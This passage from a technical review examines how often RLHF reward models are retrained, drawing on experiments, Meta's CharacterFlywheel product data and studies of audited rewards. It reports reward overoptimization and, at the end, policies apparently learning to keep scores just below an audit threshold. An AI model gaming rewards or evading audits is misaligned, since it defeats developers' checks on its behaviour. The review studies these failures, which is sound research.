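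| Compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true quality | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is better than a developer could expect. The version that produced it checked all eight responses against the simulated human before choosing one, while standard training used a judgment of only the response it had chosen. Some of the advantage may come from that extra information.

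The second result is the practical one, but the evidence for it is weak. Counting ties as half a win reduces the win rate to 52.5%. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 if two-sided. Each method also had only one training run.

The simulated human was also unusual because it was a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from. It rated responses by the probability it assigned them, so "true quality" during training meant resembling the original model's typical output. The reported win rates don't include the untrained model, so they can't rule out that the corrected policies did better partly because they changed less.

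The experiment also made collapse more likely than it would be in most large systems, because the researchers trained only the final layer of the reward model and didn't reuse earlier comparisons. In their simulation, they had linked collapse to limited capacity and limited memory, so the language-model test can't show how much the correction would add to a system where both limits had already been addressed.

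### Successive batches in a Meta product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a deployed product. Meta trained 15 successive models for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting each from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint with 70 billion parameters. Like Anthropic, Meta added new comparisons to the old ones.

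The report gives the accuracy of four reward models, trained between September and December 2024, on each batch of human comparisons. For each new batch, the table shows the accuracy of the previous reward model and of the next one, which was trained on data from that batch. Annotators judged responses in finished conversations for the static comparisons and chatted with the character themselves for the interactive ones.

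| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a reward model only a month or so old was nearly useless on new interactive conversations. Retraining raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points without making the reward models worse on older batches, which suggests pooling prevented the kind of forgetting seen in Llama 2.

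Changes in the policy may explain only part of this result, although it looks like strong support for frequent retraining. If gradual change were the main cause, an old reward model should get steadily worse. The September model's accuracy instead dropped at once and then stayed level, at 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches. Nie and colleagues concluded that each batch contained fairly distinct preference patterns. Those could come from different users, characters or annotators as well as from new policies. Comparing the old and new policies on the same prompts, with the same annotators, would separate these causes.

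Noisy test labels also mean that a reward model can improve noticeably with little change in its measured accuracy. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses. Training raised a reward model's accuracy by about 4 points on pairs where all three agreed, but by at most about 1 point when the test used one annotator's label chosen at random.

Meta also tested recency more directly by running reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with prompts from the latest model's conversations and once with prompts from earlier models' conversations. In a trial with real users, the recent prompts raised the depth of engagement (how much people use the characters when they use them at all) by 10.6% and its breadth (how regularly they use them) by 1.6%. The experiment supports keeping the prompts up to date, but it doesn't show how often to retrain the reward model.

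Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimization. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement, but the twelfth version reduced engagement depth by 2.9% and left breadth almost unchanged. A reward model had scored that version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. The team took the mismatch as a sign of overfitting and began to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning, with 60% as the target. In effect, this limited the amount of optimization in each round, and the next three versions improved engagement again.

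The recovery also depended on people watching for specific problems. For example, Meta's team noticed in its monitoring that the twelfth version used far too many emojis, so it changed the instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. Collecting new comparisons under the old instructions might not have solved the problem.

The product's overall improvement doesn't measure the benefit of retraining, because Meta also added image generation and changed its training algorithm. Engagement is also a questionable measure of quality. People may spend more time with a character for reasons they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and retraining on better predictions of engagement would not correct that.

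### How often to collect fresh judgments

None of these studies varied the number of rounds while holding the total number of comparisons fixed, so the best schedule is still unknown. Meta's reward models for its characters were 25 to 41 days apart, compared with about a week at Anthropic, but neither company reported testing a different interval.

Correcting a problem can take several rounds of retraining. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a bias that RLHF had amplified in a model's responses, using five rounds that each pooled the data and restarted from the initial policy. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth, once the preference data had become less biased, and the policy's gains in overall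 quality shrank at the same time. Pooling may contribute to the delay because the old comparisons that taught the bias stay in the dataset, but the experiment did not test this.

The reward model can also be retrained during policy training without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this by giving more weight to existing comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write, which makes the reward model more accurate on such responses. In the paper's experiments, this method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stopped improving early.

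Once training has moved a policy far enough, a dataset collected from the initial policy may contain few or no responses like its current ones, and reweighting can't supply the missing human judgments. The method seems best suited to keeping a batch of data useful for longer between rounds of human labeling.

Developers could also add better judgments during a training run without retraining the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They "audited" a random share of responses, replacing the proxy reward with a gold reward and subtracting a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They varied the share of responses audited, adjusting the fine to keep the expected penalty the same. Raising the share from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while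 rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than none.

Frequent, mild checks were therefore more effective than occasional severe ones, but they required ten times as many gold judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer with a fixed labeling budget should choose them. Audits aimed at suspiciously high scores had no clear advantage, per audit, over random ones. The researchers also found early signs that policies under the targeted rule were learning to keep their scores just below the threshold for an audit.
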